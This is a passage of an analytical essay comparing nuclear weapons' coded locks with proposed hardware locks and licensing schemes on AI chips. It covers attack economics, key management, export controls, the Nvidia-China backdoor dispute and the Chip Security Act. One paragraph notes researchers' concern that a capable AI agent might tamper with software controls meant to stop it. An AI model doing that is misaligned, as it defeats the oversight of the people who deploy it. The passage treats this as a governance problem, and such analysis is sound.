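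Supporters differ over how much work remains. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible but expect early models to compromise on security. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" for AI training and argue that credible mechanisms already exist. They also concede that the hardware changes are not ready, and Ansari's ratings support that concession more than the claim that credible mechanisms exist. Sandia had already demonstrated a working switch when Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in 1962, whereas no government could order an equivalent lock for AI chips today.

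### Which nuclear precedents the proposals cite

Few writers on chip locks cite PALs. The clearest exception is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which mentions them while discussing a chip that would start a large training run only after several parties had signed their approval. The paper describes PALs as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon.

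PALs are a weak precedent for control by several parties, because one person who knows the whole code can open the lock. Split combinations and the two-person rule were procedures for the people around the weapon, and the lock itself could not detect how many of them had agreed. PALs are, however, a strong precedent for keeping a device from working until a distant authority sends a code.

Other nuclear comparisons are more common. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, and *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI chips to fissile material. Sastry and colleagues also compare computing with uranium, but note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. They add that chips are harder to detect at borders because they are not radioactive. These comparisons are mainly about keeping track of dangerous items, while PALs are more relevant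 once someone has the item and wants to use it.

### Weapons and chips compared

| | Nuclear weapons with coded locks | AI chips with the proposed locks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and holder | A state owns the weapon, and its own forces usually hold it | The buyer usually owns and holds the chip, while someone else may control its lock |
| Number of units | Thousands | Millions |
| Guards | Work for the state that controls the lock | Work for the buyer, who may be the attacker |
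| Time for an attack | Often hours or days, unless a host government takes the weapon | Years, though the chip loses value as better ones appear |
| Design | Secret | Commercial, and possibly open to everyone |
| Destructive tamper response | The owner can rebuild the weapon at its plant | The buyer loses an expensive product |
| Keys | Headquarters can keep a code unused for years | The authorizer has to issue new licenses constantly |
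| Result of one defeat | Possibly a usable nuclear weapon | One usable chip, or millions if the method works on all of them |

An attacker can practice much more easily on chips than on nuclear weapons. A terrorist group with one stolen warhead might get a single attempt. Suppose each attempt to break into a chip's enclosure has a 10 percent chance of success and a failed attempt destroys the chip. An attacker with 100 chips, costing $3 million at $30,000 each, would almost certainly succeed at least once. Petrie wants the off-switch to withstand a secret project with a budget of $1 billion, which could afford to ruin thousands of chips while perfecting a method.

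Mistaken tamper responses would also become routine. If each chip has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of destroying itself by accident, 2,500 out of five million would be lost each year, worth $75 million at the same price. Data centers already replace broken chips, so they could probably absorb losses of that size, but buyers would object to paying for a device that works against them. Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors over hardware that is supposed to prevent it. Such evidence can deter a company that expects an inspection, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips that inspectors will never see.

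Petrie argues that an attacker would have to disable most of a chip's many security blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas someone attacking a nuclear lock needs to find only one way around it. The defender loses this advantage if all the blocks share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs in each chip, including some that use no cryptography, much as weapons engineers use two different kinds of strong link. Ansari considers the flexHEG enclosure easier to harden physically, but warns that its guarantee processor would be a single point of failure.

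A chip can use much stronger cryptography than a PAL because nobody has to type the code. A security block that stores only a public key has no secret to extract, so the designers can publish the whole design. American rules keep almost every test of a nuclear lock secret, but independent engineers could attack a chip lock with a published design and report what they found. An update could fix flaws in the software but not in the circuits, which would keep their flaws for the life of the chip.

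The keys, however, would be more exposed than a nuclear unlock code. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses per block per day. The authorizer would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. People could not review each one, so a computer would have to sign them automatically. An attacker who controlled that computer could issue licenses to anyone.

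Losing the keys would be just as serious, because chips could no longer get licenses and would permanently stop working. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. Petrie also recommends licenses that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not immediately shut down a data center, but longer licenses would also give a thief more time to use stolen chips.

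### The same risk in thousands of warheads and millions of chips

Assume that every lock, on a warhead or a chip, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bypassed each year, independently of the others.

| | 5,000 warheads | 5 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bypasses per year | 0.05, or one every 20 years | 50 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | About 5% | Almost 100% |

Attackers would bypass a thousand times as many chip locks as warhead locks, but the warheads would still be the greater danger. One warhead can destroy a city, while 50 chips are far too few to train a leading AI model. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Attackers would unlock that many in a year only if the risk per chip were 1 in 500, which is 200 times the risk in the example. A chip's lock can therefore be much weaker than a warhead's if failures are independent.

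But bypasses probably would not be independent, because chips of the same model are nearly identical. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance per year that someone discovers a cheap method that works on all five million. That adds an expected 50,000 unlocked chips a year, a thousand times the number from isolated bypasses. A flaw shared by all 5,000 warheads would be alarming too, but a thief would still have to get past guards to reach each one. Buyers already have the chips, and they could learn the method from each other.

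Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. With 50 batches, one key would unlock 100,000 chips, ten times the number the design is supposed to protect. Keeping the loss below 10,000 chips would take more than 500 keys, and the authorizer would have to store them separately so that one theft did not expose them all. Separate keys would not help against a flaw in the design.

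A successful bypass can also have effects that relocking the chips would not undo. Someone who trains a dangerous model on unlocked chips can copy it to other computers, and Sastry and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

### A company restraining its own staff

PALs are the best precedent for a company that wants to control what its own employees do with its chips. The company owns the chips, keeps them in its own buildings and chooses who holds the keys, much as the American government does with its warheads. The company could require a license from a separate office before anyone started a training run above a certain size. A researcher without a license would be unable to start the run, just as a missile crew without the code can't use its weapon.

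The lock would not have to be especially strong, because the researcher would have to bypass it on thousands of chips while colleagues and security staff were nearby. The company could repair any chips that a tamper response disabled. It would also have less reason to fear a hidden switch, since it would control both the lock and the chips.

Such a lock would not restrain the company's leaders, who could approve any run they liked or tell the office to approve everything. A regulator that relied on the lock would have to check how the company had set it, because a lock with a known code can look the same as a secure one, as the all-zero Minuteman codes showed.

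The subordinate could also be an AI model. Companies now use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and Axios describes a software control from Salesforce's MuleSoft that stops an agent by blocking the credentials it needs. Ma and Forzani argue that a capable model with broad access to a computer might tamper with software controls, so they want the restraint in hardware that software cannot reach. Such a model is like a custodian because it has legitimate access to equipment it might misuse. But a throttle also needs someone or something to notice the misuse, and Ma and Forzani leave that problem to other researchers.

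### A state restraining foreign buyers

The American government could require locks on exported chips to keep foreign buyers from reselling the chips or using them in forbidden ways. The most relevant nuclear case is Ukraine, where Moscow's control of the codes gave diplomats time to negotiate, although nobody knows how long the locks would have withstood a serious attempt to bypass them.

Delaying an attacker may be more useful with chips than with nuclear weapons. If a chip is useful for five years, a lock that takes 18 months to defeat removes 30 percent of its useful life, and the buyer falls behind competitors in the meantime. The uranium and plutonium in Ukraine's warheads did not become obsolete. But Russia eventually recovered the warheads, while the United States may never find a smuggled chip.

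An expiring license would also give the seller more lasting power than a PAL gives its owner. The seller could stop renewing licenses years after the sale, perhaps over a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that American export controls already encourage other countries to develop a chip industry that needs no American parts, and a lock under American control would add to that incentive.

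Supporters reply that buyers could gain something too. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify where chips were, it might not have to extend its export controls to countries that smugglers use as intermediaries. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, rebuilding.tech's proposal for the export rules of early 2025, would have lowered the limit of 1,700 chips that buyers in less trusted countries could get under a simplified procedure, but let them reach the original limit if the additional chips had certified security features. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that such features would reduce the number of working smuggled chips but not replace export controls.

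### China's dispute with Nvidia

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

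Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared such features to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in that chip that others could have exploited. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with the remote-wipe function on a phone, because the phone's owner controls that function and can choose not to use it.

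Nvidia is right that a kill switch creates a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and American nuclear weapons have the same weakness. The United States accepts that risk because it also benefits from the control. A Chinese buyer of a locked American chip would bear the risk while Washington got the benefit. Pakistani officials had a similar objection to American locks for their nuclear weapons. The suspicion didn't depend on proof of a hidden switch in either case.

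The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks are neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, because the software would be transparent, under the control of the chip's owner, and separate from the owner's work. It would use the secure channels Nvidia already uses to check chips remotely. This answers much of Nvidia's objection, but an owner who controls the software can presumably also turn it off. The seller would then know only that a chip had stopped replying, which could mean that someone had smuggled, unplugged or stored it.

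### American chip-security legislation

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect smuggling of AI chips to China. It would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but the mechanism does not have to be a lock or even part of the chip. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also accepts periodic inspections at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement.

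In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible because in December 2025 Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in.

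Nvidia has since gone further. It will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track the chips for American government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the changes on November 30, just before the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

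As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act had not become law, but congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, and he gave it on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". The same package would include two related bills, one banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

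Rehman, who supports the bill's aim but has no legal background, considers it too weak. Periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait for the requirement. Other provisions reflect the worry that controls could be too strong. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft chip-security bill that avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

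The Chip Security Act would create something closer to an inventory system than to a PAL. American officials could use it to learn that a chip had gone to the wrong country, but it would not stop the chip from working there. It would also avoid much of the danger of mistaken shutdowns and stolen keys, which may make it easier for buyers to accept.

### States restraining each other

Some researchers hope that rival states could use chip locks to enforce agreements, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that flexHEG's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance. Several states could each hold a key, and a large training run would need signatures from all or most of them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for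 AI*, likens this kind of control to "distributing a veto."

PALs did not bind the state that owned the weapons. Even under the two-key arrangement for the Thor missiles, the United States had other missiles that needed no British key. A chip agreement would have the same gap if a state could train its models on chips outside the agreement.

The choice between a veto and a majority vote would be difficult. Suppose five states each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing their key or becoming unable to sign. If all five must sign, the chance of a deadlock is about 10 percent per year. If any four are enough, it falls to about 0.4 percent, but four states could then overrule the fifth. A major power would probably refuse to give its rivals that much control over its computing. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a veto concentrates power in each state that holds one and could block beneficial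 projects. To vote sensibly, a state would also need details of a rival's training run that the rival wanted to keep secret.

Each state would also have to be sure that the lock had no spare key and that every chip matched the agreed design, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open and the supply chain monitored to everyone's satisfaction. A factory could still depart from the published design, so Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and examining their circuits. If 10,000 chips out of five million had no working lock, inspectors would have to examine about 1,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, this would cost $45 million in destroyed chips, which is small for a treaty between major powers.

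Random samples cannot reveal chips from a secret factory. Such a factory would be hard to build today because a single company dominates some steps in advanced chip production. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues report that each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But Ansari warns that the concentration in chip production may not last much longer than it takes to develop the locks. If several countries learn to make advanced chips independently, inspectors would need access to all of their factories. Installing PALs has never required a state to give a rival comparable access to its nuclear weapons plants.
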